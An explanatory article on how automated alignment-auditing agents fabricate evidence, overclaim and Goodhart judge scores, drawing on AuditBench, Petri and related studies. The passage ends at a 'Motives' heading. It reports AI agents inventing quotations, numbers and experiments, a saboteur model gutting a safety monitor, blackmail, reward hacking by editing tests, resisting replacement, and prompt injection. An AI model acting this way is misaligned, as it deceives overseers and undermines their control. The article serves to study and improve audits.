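# Fabricated findings and Goodharting by automated auditing agents

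## How an automated audit works and where it goes wrong

In an automated audit, one AI model investigates another. The investigator, or auditing agent, is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that can use tools. It sends messages to the model under study, called the target model, reads the replies, tries something else, and finally writes a report. Developers run these audits before releasing a model to learn, for example, whether it flatters users, deceives them or sabotages its assigned work. People used to do all of this by hand and still do part of it, but it takes many hours of expert work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave this as a main reason for automating audits in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). "Alignment" here means that a model pursues the aims its developers intended.

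An audit produces findings, each of which is a claim about the target model together with the evidence for it. For example, a finding might be the claim that "this model invents citations on safety topics", plus three conversations in which it did so. In a fabricated finding, the agent cites evidence that doesn't exist, such as a reply the target never gave or an experiment the agent never ran. In an overclaimed finding, the evidence is real but doesn't support the conclusion, or doesn't show that the behaviour is as common or serious as the agent claims. Fixation is more a fault of the investigation than of the write-up. The agent stays with an early or familiar hypothesis even though the evidence points elsewhere, or even though it hasn't looked for any. Goodharting means raising a score in ways that don't improve the quality it is supposed to measure. The term comes from the economist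 Charles Goodhart, who observed that measures become less reliable once people aim at them.

### One audit, step by step

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) published the full prompts and tools of their auditing agent in *AuditBench*, so a reader can follow a run quite closely. For one case study, they trained the target model to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to treat everyone else normally. The agent is not told this beforehand.

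The researchers tell the agent in its system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that the target has a planted "quirk", defined as a reproducible pattern that would matter in deployment. They exclude some things, such as ordinary refusals and garbled text. They also ask the agent to keep a research log and write one file for each suspected quirk.

Other audits begin from scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source auditing tool, takes a list of "seed instructions", each a short description of a situation to stage. One seed has the auditing agent pose as a hospital administrator and give the target access to a monitoring system it could switch off. For each seed, a separate agent plays out the scenario with the target, and another language model, the judge, scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.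 The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a joint project with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute and comes with over 170 seeds.

Errors can enter at this point, before the target produces any output. Seeds about sabotage will reveal little about flattery. Telling the agent that a quirk definitely exists is accurate in AuditBench, but in an audit of an ordinary model it would probably push the agent towards a false alarm.

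The agent then probes the target model. By default, AuditBench's agent can set a system prompt, send messages and continue a conversation. Petri's agent can do more. Anthropic says it can invent tools for the target, make up what those tools return, roll the conversation back, and "prefill" the target's reply by writing its first words. With this much control, the agent can easily cause the behaviour it then reports. While building Petri, Anthropic tested whether targets would report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative, and found the agent nudging them with questions like "Are there any authorities that should know?" If a target then writes to the authorities, the transcript is genuine, but the finding "this model reports wrongdoing unprompted" is overclaimed because the agent suggested reporting.

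The favouritism towards Anthropic rarely shows up in plain chat, because the target behaves normally until a user mentions the affiliation. A tool that makes the target write the user's side of a conversation helped. The target wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent a hypothesis. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on one version of the model and in 15 of 16 on another. Agents also become fixated when forming hypotheses, because a single observation usually fits several explanations and they think of the well-known ones first. With a different target, for example, agents interpreted mounting enthusiasm as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

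The agent then has to test its idea, so it probes how the target treats users from different AI labs. The researchers instruct it to make this sort of contrast by comparing the suspected trigger with a close neighbour that differs in one respect, an unrelated value from the same category, and a neutral baseline. The user from another lab is needed to distinguish "praises Anthropic researchers" from "praises AI researchers", and the neutral user is needed to distinguish both from "praises everyone". An agent that stops at the first warm reply draws too broad a conclusion from real evidence.

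The agent then writes up the finding. The file should include the trigger, the change in behaviour, the controls that did not produce that change, verbatim quotations from the target, and the agent's confidence. The agent has the most opportunity to fabricate at this step because it writes from whatever it has kept in its context and log, and Anthropic noticed that its own agents sometimes struggled to keep track of the state of a long investigation. The agent could therefore present a partly retained reply as a verbatim quotation, or report a control that it planned but did not run.

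Once the agent has generated 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the researchers make it cut its list to at most ten candidates. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then decides whether any of them captures the planted behaviour. The judge receives the true description and the agent's predictions but not the transcripts, so it cannot detect invented quotations.

In a pre-release audit there is no true description to give the judge, so it scores transcripts instead. Petri's judge reads each transcript and scores it on 36 default dimensions, including "user deception" and "self-preservation". It can go wrong in the same ways as the agent. Anthropic reports that the judge tended to hallucinate details of transcripts, though less so once it had to extract quotations before summarising. It also reports that judges occasionally marked a transcript as misaligned when the rubric explicitly excluded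 the case. The scores can also be Goodharted. If developers select or train auditing agents to produce transcripts that the judge rates as alarming, they will get more such transcripts, but the agents may not be any better at auditing.

The last step condenses everything into a report, which can omit important findings. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a light version of Anthropic's real audit, with about 700 seeds and about 2,100 transcripts. Their five targets included three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work without concealing it. One of these was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor and responded by making the detection functions return nothing. The judge's summaries of single transcripts almost always flagged such episodes, but the overall report flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It missed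 the evidence against the other two among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed some vaguer misbehaviour, and the average scores did not reveal them either. A person had to read the highest-scoring transcripts to find them.

### False findings and missed problems

Every sentence in that report could have been true, and it would still have let two saboteurs through. So an audit can fail in two directions. A false finding is a claim in the report that does not hold for the target. A missed problem is something wrong with the target that the report leaves out. Two fractions keep track of them:

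- precision = true findings ÷ all findings in the report
- recall = true problems in the report ÷ all true problems of the target

Suppose a target has five real problems. The agent reports eight findings, of which three are correct and concern three different problems. Precision is 3/8, or 37.5%, and recall is 3/5, or 60%. If the agent then adds twelve guesses, one of which correctly identifies a fourth problem, recall rises to 4/5, or 80%, and precision drops to 4/20, or 20%. Scoring by recall alone favors the longer report, but whether it is better depends on how much harm a missed problem does and on who has to read the sixteen incorrect findings.

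The four errors do not correspond one-to-one with the two fractions. Fixation often lowers both, because the agent reports a familiar but false diagnosis and misses the real problem. Fabrication can leave both unchanged, because a correct claim counts as a success for precision even if the agent invented the quotation supporting it. Fabrication still puts readers who want to act on the report at risk, since the next invented quotation may support a false claim.

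### Where the right answers come from

Calculating either fraction requires a list of what is actually wrong with the target, and nobody has such a list for an ordinary model. Developers can check single findings, for instance by repeating a conversation to see whether the reply recurs, but repetition doesn't show them what the audit overlooked. They also don't always agree on what counts as a problem. Anthropic expects reasonable people to differ over the definition of "misaligned behavior", and warns that a model's overall Petri scores rarely mean much in absolute terms because they depend on the mix of scenarios. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the difficulty is more basic, because researchers have to work with proxies for alignment, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much those proxies have to do with alignment itself. It also argues that mistakes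 in automated alignment research will probably be harder to spot than mistakes in human research.

The usual way around this is to train a model to have a particular fault, keep the fault secret from the auditors, and then compare their report with the known fault. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) used this method in an "auditing game" with human teams. The researchers made up 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that imitate human ratings to score a chatbot's responses during training. One flaw was rating recipes higher for containing chocolate, even when it didn't suit the dish. The researchers taught the target model about the flaws through invented documents and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It exploited the other five as well, which is their evidence that it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever reward models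 rate highly. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

Four teams investigated without knowing any of that. To win, a team had to trace the odd behaviour to the reward-model flaws and name more than 90% of them. Three teams won, all with access to the training data. On one of these teams, a single researcher found the decisive documents in 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send messages to the target. After more than 70 researcher-hours, it had no correct explanation and had identified less than 15% of the behaviours. Marks and colleagues report that false leads were common even among the winners. Two teams spent time on the target's claim that the year was 2025, and some looked for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures it often put in brackets. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's shorter account of the game, advises against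 drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams, because there were only four and real models may not come with a small set of documents that explains the fault.

People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. An auditing agent can start afresh each time, which is partly why Anthropic built three of them in 2025. The investigator agent explores a target freely with chat, searches of the training data and interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. It solved the Marks game in 13% of runs, and in 42% when Anthropic pooled many parallel runs to get around its fixation on early hypotheses. Anthropic cautions that this result may not carry over to other targets, because it used the Marks game both to develop the investigator and to test it. The evaluation agent builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its test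 separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The breadth-first red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours and left a person to review the many suspicious transcripts.

### AuditBench

AuditBench provides 56 test models, a firmer basis for measurement than a single model with one hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as constant flattery, appear in nearly every conversation, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

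The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 documents about the behaviour, written as though someone had already discovered it in the fictitious assistant. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked. An earlier write-up by Sheshadri and colleagues, a blog post of March 2026, reports that the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts. Because such models are easy to audit, the researchers also trained the targets not to confess. They collected confessions with an automated interrogator and had another model rewrite them into harmless replies, which they used in two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the target to imitate the harmless replies. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO)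 also uses the original confessions, as examples to avoid, and produces targets that confess less. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every model 16 times with each of 13 tool settings, for a total of 896 runs per setting. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs (the blog post has about 37%). Success varied a good deal with the training recipe. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models taught not to confess through supervised fine-tuning, and in 22.2% of runs on transcript-trained models taught with KTO. Nobody knows which recipe, if any, produces faults like those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow implanted faults may be easier to find than faults that emerge more diffusely.

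AuditBench measures something close to recall, with ten guesses allowed. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rate doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. Measuring that requires a negative control, a clean model that goes through the same audit. Treutlein and colleagues included two, and their human auditor noted some red flags but put the chance that either was a saboteur below 50%.

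Even when researchers plant a fault in a model, they don't have a complete list of its faults. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour they had not planted, and in about a fifth of them the target finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message itself. Nearly all of these transcripts came from KTO models, and the cause was a bug in the training data. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Before that correction, an agent that reported this behaviour would have been right but received no credit.

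## Invented evidence

An auditing agent can name the right fault and still make up the evidence for it. AuditBench's success rates can't show when this happens, because its judge isn't given the transcripts, and none of the studies described below measured how often auditing agents invent evidence about a target model. The closest measurements are of agents that do scientific research, models that check documents for errors, and models that explain another system's decisions. Their rates can't be applied to audits, but these systems face much the same problems as auditing agents, such as a tool that fails or a form that requires evidence they don't have.

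### A report beside its log

The following example is constructed. An auditing agent suspects that a target model goes easy on weak business plans when the user has already put money into them. Its log has five entries:

1. The agent sends a weak plan ten times, each time adding that the user has invested their savings. Ten replies come back. Seven praise the plan without mentioning a risk, and one of these begins "This is a strong plan, and your commitment shows."
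2. The agent sends the same plan ten times without the remark about savings. The tool times out after four replies, one of which praises the plan without mentioning a risk.
3. The agent tries step 2 again. The tool returns an error and no replies.
4. The agent makes a note to try a user whose friend has invested.
5. The agent starts writing.

The report then contains this paragraph:

> The target praises weak business plans when users have invested in them. It praised the plan without mentioning a risk in 7 of 10 conversations with investors, compared with 2 of 10 with non-investors. A repeat of the non-investor test gave the same figure. The effect disappeared when the investor was a friend of the user. The target explained in one reply, "You've already put your savings in, so I won't dwell on the risks."

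| Statement in the report | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 with investors | Ten replies, seven with praise and no risk | Supported |
| 2 of 10 with non-investors | Four replies, one with praise and no risk | Unsupported: number filled in after a failed step |
| The repeat gave the same figure | An error and no replies | Unsupported: tool result never returned |
| No effect when a friend had invested | A note about a future test | Unsupported: experiment never run |
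| The quoted explanation | No such reply | Unsupported: invented quotation |

The suspicion may well be correct, but the log only weakly supports it. If the savings made no difference, a gap at least as large as 7 of 10 against 1 of 4, in the suspected direction, would occur by chance about 17% of the time (one-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts). With the invented 2 of 10 in place of 1 of 4, that drops to about 3.5%, below the 5% threshold many researchers use. The six invented replies therefore make weak evidence look solid. The invented quotation probably does more harm, because in it the target admits to a motive that appears nowhere in the real replies.

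### Quotations and citations

An agent that has to supply a verbatim quotation but has no suitable reply could leave the space empty, go back and look for a reply, or invent a quotation that sounds like the target, which is easy for a language model. A template with a space for evidence probably encourages invention, but this is conjecture, since none of these studies compared reports written with and without such a template.

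In the closest case, an audit of documents, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 published papers for *When Auditors Fabricate*: a typo, a reversed claim (for instance "robust" changed to "fragile") and an absurd phrase (for instance "supply chain" changed to "dolphin choir"). They asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers. It found 21 of the 36 errors in papers it received singly or in two small batches, and 4 of the 144 errors in the other 48 papers, which it received in six batches of eight.

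In those larger batches the model returned the table it had been asked for, without reporting any failure to read the papers. The table gave page numbers, the supposed original wording and the model's reasoning, but it was filled with phrases such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster" that appear in none of the papers. In one paper with a planted "volcano dance", the model reported a "disco dance" in the right place, so it may have had part of the text and guessed the rest. Parekh and colleagues think the model inferred what kind of answer they expected and wrote one to match. AuditBench's agent is in a similar position because it starts with the information that there is a quirk to find.

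The cause of the collapse is less clear. The researchers attribute it to scale, but a batch of seven papers had gone fairly well (15 of 21 errors found), and one more paper per batch can hardly explain such a drop. They also supplied every paper as a web address, and they acknowledge that the model may have failed to fetch the text. If so, the collapse is better described as a model covering for a failed tool than as a model given too much to read. They tested one model, scored a single run of each condition and didn't count the invented findings. The study therefore shows that a model acting as an auditor can invent whole tables of evidence, but not how often this happens.

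Agents can also present text recalled from memory as evidence. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), an account of agents for the Earth sciences, describes a literature review in which 7 of 21 cited DOIs (the permanent identifiers of publications) did not appear in any search result the agent saw. Some had formatting errors characteristic of text recalled from training. A recalled DOI may belong to a real paper, but the review implied that the agent had found that paper in its search. An auditing agent's training data presumably includes many descriptions of flattering or deceptive chatbots, so the agent could similarly write a typical reply from memory and present it as evidence, though none of these studies tested this.

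A quotation can also mislead when it does appear in the transcript. The faulty AuditBench targets that wrote the user's next message themselves left transcripts containing requests no user had made. In a dedicated test, Sheshadri and colleagues found such text in 66.3% of the worst-affected model's responses before their correction and in 0.6% after it. If an agent quotes one of these lines as the user's request, comparing the quotation with the transcript would not expose the mistake.

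### Numbers after a failed step

When a download failed, some of the agents in *From FAIR to AWARE* generated random numbers and stored them in variables named like climate or weather model output, so later steps could treat them as real data. The developers' code checker now stops any run in which it finds this pattern, and it has already stopped some. The developers also require a tool that can't reach its source to return an explicit failure that identifies what is missing, so that the agent can report the problem honestly.

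Some filled-in numbers are roughly right. One of these agents stated that an inland city lay "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline", though the data it had received contained no such distance. The figure came from the model's general knowledge and was close to correct, but it looked the same as the numbers that did come from the data. An auditing agent would make the same mistake if it estimated how often the target flatters users and reported the estimate as a count, even if a later test confirmed the number.

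*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found agents inventing results in research tasks. The benchmark removes the key results from the text of 20 astrophysics papers and asks agents to recompute them from the data. Its 111 tasks range from counting stars in a catalogue to rebuilding a method for simulating gravity. For each task, the agent fills in a fixed set of numerical fields, and a program compares the entries with the published values. In the first runs, the experts who read the logs occasionally flagged agents that had entered "best-guess fallback" answers instead of computed ones. Agents also sometimes claimed to have obtained results by procedures, such as "visual inspection", that they had not carried out.

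A side experiment by Ye and colleagues offers some evidence about the cause. When they left the published values in the papers, some agents scored at least 15 to 20% higher by copying them, despite instructions not to. The agents often did this after several failed attempts at the calculation. This supports the idea that agents substitute an available number when a step fails, but the researchers measured the gain in score, not how many failures ended in substitution. They also give no rate for the fallback answers. After they improved the prompts and the masking, they saw no evidence of guessing or cheating in the final runs. The agents used models from 2025, the best of which averaged 22% on the tasks, so they had many failures they could have covered up. Newer models fail less often on work like this, which may give them fewer occasions to invent results without changing what they do when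 they fail.

Time limits can't fully explain this behavior. Agents in ReplicationBench had up to six hours, and most stopped well before that. OpenAI's o3 quit after a median of five minutes and o4-mini after two, often wrongly claiming that the task was impossible or needed too much computation. Pressure to finish is still a natural explanation, but if there was any, I would again conjecture that it probably came from training that rewards a completed answer.

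*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) compares models' accuracy when they choose to answer with their accuracy when they are forced to. Models answered financial questions from a folder of documents, and had to submit an answer, a confidence score and a list of evidence files. When irrelevant documents were added to the folder, some models used up their search budget and had to answer anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 87.8% of the cases where it answered freely and 44.0% of those where it was forced to, compared with 87.0% and 71.6% for Claude Fable 5. Part of the gap must come from the questions, since hard ones use up more of the budget, and a wrong answer needn't involve invented evidence. But a form that requires an answer gives the agent no way to report that it ran out of evidence, and many audit templates could have the same defect.

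### Work that never took place

An agent can also describe a whole experiment that it did not run. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence. It asked nine agents to write follow-up papers to 15 scientific papers. A judge model compared each of the 135 resulting papers with the agent's code and logs, and failed 114 (84%) on integrity. The most common reasons were claims of work the agent never did, mismatches between the paper, the code and the planned procedure, and numbers that contradicted the records.

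The instructions stated the rules in advance, including that every number must trace back to a log entry, so the agents can't have been unaware of them. The agents also had no time limit, and Lee and colleagues relaunched any that stopped early, for up to five rounds, until the agent judged its own submission complete. In the logs, they noticed weaknesses that included lenient self-checking and a habit of reducing the scope of the work without being told to. This habit could lead fairly innocently to a false claim if an agent plans five comparisons, runs two, and then writes the methods section from the plan. The constructed log above contains the same slip, where a note about a future test is later reported as a result.

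A paper had to pass every item on the integrity list, and a single mismatch was enough to fail it, so the 84% is not a rate of fabrication. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the model behind the most successful agent, which had 11 passes out of 15. When *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, Opus passed twice as many.

They also checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. For each one, they looked for the number in the agent's files and, if it was there, checked whether it belonged to the result the sentence described. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. In one paper, for example, the agent gave 0.1000 as the result for a particular model, but the best match in its files was a configuration setting. A minority of the unsupported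 numbers had no source in the files. Even those may not be invented, because an agent can compute a value without saving it. There were almost no failures on the integrity-list items that would catch deliberate cheating, such as typing results directly into the code.

This suggests that most "fabricated" results, at least among research agents, are mix-ups in the write-up. That may not reassure the reader of an audit. If an agent reports the figure from one prompt as the figure for another, the result it cites doesn't exist, even if the mistake was honest. But the remedy is different, because an agent that mislabels its own results mainly needs better records, while one that fills gaps with random numbers needs a way to report the gaps.

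Some claims have no records behind them. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken. The model had no tool for running code, yet it told users that it had run Python programs, and it defended such claims when users questioned them. In one conversation it said it had run the code on a laptop outside the chat. The model was a chatbot answering ordinary requests, so the case shows that an agent can invent an experiment without a report template or a long investigation.

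### Results that have left the context

Transluce suggested a possible cause of o3's fabrications. The private reasoning that o3 writes before a reply does not remain in its context, the text it can draw on, when the next message arrives. If a user then asks how it obtained a number, o3 no longer has access to that reasoning and may make up a plausible account. The same could happen to an auditing agent once early conversations have dropped out of its context or survive only as summaries. That would fit the trouble Anthropic's agents had with long investigations, but it remains a hypothesis for auditing agents.

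Figures from Alfaqeeh and colleagues give only weak support for the idea that agents with longer runs do worse, as one might expect if lost context were the main cause. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 1.3 hours per paper and passed 97.8% of the individual integrity items, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took 19.5 hours and passed 64.6%. But Claude Opus 4.8 took 4.8 hours and passed 65.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 took 5.3 hours and passed 90.4%. Kimi K3 did worse than DeepSeek in less than a third of the time. The choice of model seems to matter a great deal. Hours are also a poor measure of context, since an agent can spend most of a day waiting for one simulation.

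### Invented reasons for real numbers

Audit reports also explain why the target did what it did, and an agent can make up the explanation even when every figure around it is correct. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, studied this with a simple program that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. The program keeps an explicit numerical estimate of demand, which the researchers knew at every hour. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini write a one-sentence explanation of each action, and found three ways the explanations failed.

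In the first test they added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten hours, which shifted the program's estimate by up to 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations included doubts about the readings. GPT-4o described one resulting increase in generation as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick". But the researchers tried only one size of error, which wasn't much larger than the program's usual error of about 403 megawatts. They also didn't check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. The explainers may tend to miss false readings, or the error may have been too small for anyone to notice.

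For the second test, the researchers picked 20 wrong actions for each model. They counted an action as wrong if it went against the next change in demand and the program had rated an action in the right direction more highly. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20, and Gemini justified 19. The models described the mistakes as saving costs, smoothing demand or following the forecast. They cited correct figures but invented the justifications.

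It is uncertain how much these rates mean. The prompt's question about why the program "chose" the action presupposes a good reason, and Raval and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for that kind of prompt. They did not try a neutral wording. They also did not log how they selected the 20 cases, they wrote down the exact criterion for a wrong action only after the experiment, and all the cases come from about eight days of data. Even under normal conditions, the explanations scored only 72.2% on their combined quality measure. But a similar situation arises in auditing, where an agent that has to explain why a target behaved badly may supply a motive for random variation between replies, just as these models supplied a reason for a mistake.

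The third failure came from text hidden in the data. The researchers placed instructions in a label attached to the demand readings and could get all three models to reveal earlier parts of their prompt. Other attacks worked on only some of the models. These results are rough, since a table and a figure in the paper disagree about some of them. Auditing agents also read untrusted text, in the form of the target's replies, so a target could in principle steer what an agent writes about it. This experiment provides no evidence about whether any target has done so.

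Sánchez documents one case from actual use in which Claude Fable 5 combined accurate tables of numbers with fabricated claims about structure. He doesn't use it to estimate a rate, but it suggests a risk for people who spot-check reports. Numbers are the easiest thing to check, and a reader who finds them all correct may reasonably but wrongly trust the text around them.

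## Overclaimed findings

An agent can quote a real reply accurately and still conclude too much from it. Suppose a target model tells a user who has stopped taking a prescribed blood-pressure drug that this is probably fine. The transcript proves only that the target gave this reply to this prompt. The agent would need other evidence to claim that the target tends to approve when people stop their medication, that it does so with real patients, that it is indifferent to their health, or that it is too dangerous to release. This could include a count of how often the target gives such replies, a comparison with real use, or a test of competing explanations.

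Human researchers overclaim too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but didn't work out how often such combinations would come up by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in papers about scheming. Nobody seems to have measured how often auditing agents, rather than people, overclaim in their reports.

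### Three bad replies in twenty

A transcript can show that a behaviour is possible, but may not show even that if it is incomplete. In a well-known example from the system card (the published safety report) for OpenAI's GPT-4, the model supposedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at lying.

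To get from a possibility to a tendency, the agent has to count. In a constructed example, it writes 20 prompts in which a user has stopped taking a prescribed drug, and the target approves in 3 of them. That is a rate of 15%, but 20 is a small sample, so the agent should give a confidence interval. The Wilson interval, a common choice for small counts, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

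where p is the observed rate (0.15), n is the number of prompts (20) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result runs from about 5% to 36%. If the agent repeatedly drew 20 prompts at random from the same pool and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate for the pool.

Even this wide interval may be too narrow. The agent might have written four basic prompts and reworded each one five times, with all three bad replies coming from rewordings of the same prompt. Its evidence would then be closer to one failure in four than three in twenty, and the interval for one in four runs from about 5% to 70%. If the agent stopped testing as soon as it had three bad replies, the 15% would also tend to be too high.

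A bigger problem is that the pool consists of prompts this agent would write while looking for this fault. The rate in ordinary use is a different quantity:

rate in use = (share of conversations about stopped drugs × rate of bad replies in them) + (share of other conversations × rate of bad replies in them)

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is about a drug the user has stopped taking. If the 15% held for real users, these conversations would produce 15 bad replies per 100,000 conversations. But the agent chose its prompts to bring out the fault, so real users may trigger it less often. They may also trigger it more often, for instance in long conversations, which the agent didn't try. The agent also has no information about the other 999 conversations. If the target gives similarly bad advice in 2% of them, the overall rate is about 2%, and if it never does, the rate is about 0.015%.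 Both rates are outside the interval from 5% to 36%, and the experiment provides no evidence for one over the other.

More prompts of the same kind would only narrow the interval. With 300 bad replies in 2,000, it would run from 13.5% to 16.6%, but the agent would still have no data on how often such conversations occur or what happens in other conversations. It would need a sample of real conversations, or at least a good estimate of how common each kind is.

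### Artificial prompts

Many findings come from scenarios that would rarely occur in practice. In one well-known experiment, a model playing a company's assistant learned from an email that an employee was having an affair, and blackmailed him. Summerfield and colleagues note that the researchers acknowledged removing the model's other ways to reach its goal and putting it under strong pressure. The experiment showed that a model can blackmail someone in such a situation, but not how often it would do so in a real workplace. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures, including sabotaged code and help with fraud, and presents them as case studies.

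An artificial prompt can distort a target's behaviour in either direction, so an artificial set-up is not enough reason to dismiss such findings. A target that suspects a test may behave better than usual, in which case the audit would understate the problem. It may also treat the test as a game, and the audit would then overstate the problem. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an investigation in which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often took test environments for puzzles that called for unconventional solutions, or for simulations without consequences.

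Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested whether realism changes the result. They used Petri, whose auditing agent normally has to invent the target's environment, and gave the agent real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to build the scenario from. In their five scenarios, the agent asks the target, a coding assistant, to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which no correct code can pass. A target that changes that test anyway is reward hacking, or passing without doing the work.

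A judge model measured realism by comparing each audit transcript with 25 transcripts from real use, one at a time, and picking the more realistic of each pair. The real transcripts came from one researcher's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the audit, and it would be about 50% if the judge couldn't tell them apart. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as agent, target and judge, the average win rate over 50 audits rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the agent had the real resources. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

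Kissane and colleagues found no clear change in Sonnet 4.5's hacking when the codebase was made more convincing. This counts against dismissing a finding just because the transcript looks staged. If the model had been hacking mainly because the codebase looked fake, hacking should have fallen. If it had been holding back for that reason, hacking should have risen. Hacking did rise slightly with an older target, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the uncertainty was large.

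The result is weaker as evidence that audits predict behaviour in real use. The judge still identified the audit in about two thirds of pairs, and the researchers suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test. With 50 audits per condition, a rise in hacking from 40% to 60%, for example, would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Every condition also included the impossible test, so the experiment made the surroundings more realistic but not the dilemma. The researchers told the agent to try other phrasings if the target behaved well and to stop once the target hacked. The hacking rate therefore reflects how often a persistent search succeeds, which may be very different from how often users run into the behaviour.

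In another scenario, the target could prevent its own replacement by a newer model. Using real resources alone left the win rate near 0%, rewriting the scenario alone raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. The comparison set this time included some real chats with harmful requests, which the judge tended to mistake for tests. A real emergency could look just as staged to a model. A critic who calls a finding an artefact should therefore identify the prompt feature that causes it and show that the behaviour disappears without that feature.

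### Admissions

An agent can also mistake a target's description of its own faults for fact. AuditBench has a clear example involving honesty steering, a tool that adds a fixed set of numbers to the target's internal activity while it answers the agent's questions. Sheshadri and colleagues computed these numbers by running an honest and a deceptive reply through the target and subtracting the activity for the deceptive reply from the activity for the honest one.

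One steering tool, intended to make targets more truthful, showed auditing agents the normal and steered replies side by side. Steered targets often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agents pursued the difference between the two replies instead of continuing with more productive tests. The tool made the audits worse: agents that had it found the planted behaviour in 22.3% of runs, compared with 35.5% for agents that could only chat with the target.

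A different version of steering beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, so steering in general wasn't the problem. That version pushed the target towards the way it replies when its answer begins with the opening words of a confession. The way the researchers set the steering strength may have contributed to the false admissions. They looked for the strength at which the most replies were coherent and gave evidence of the planted behaviour, and they didn't penalise false admissions. AuditBench doesn't penalise wrong guesses either, so the drop to 22.3% doesn't show how many false admissions ended up as findings.

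The pair of replies used for the steering came from *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of making models honest in five settings. Honesty steering did worse than simple prompts and fine-tuning. Another result shows that an admission may be weak evidence. Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve maths problems badly unless the prompt contained a password. They then had the model solve problems without the password and write the user's next message after each solution. In these messages, the simulated user objected to 77% of the wrong solutions but also to 40% of the correct ones.

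If half of the solutions are wrong, an objection raises the chance that a given solution is wrong to 0.77 ÷ (0.77 + 0.40), or about 66%. If only one in ten is wrong, an objection raises it to (0.1 × 0.77) ÷ (0.1 × 0.77 + 0.9 × 0.40), or about 18%. Serious hidden faults are presumably even rarer in audits, so most admissions of one would be false unless false admissions are very uncommon. The 40% rate of objections to correct solutions comes from one specially trained model speaking as a user, so it isn't an estimate for audits in general. But an agent that uses an admission as evidence needs a rough estimate of how often a model without the fault would make the same admission.

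### Motives

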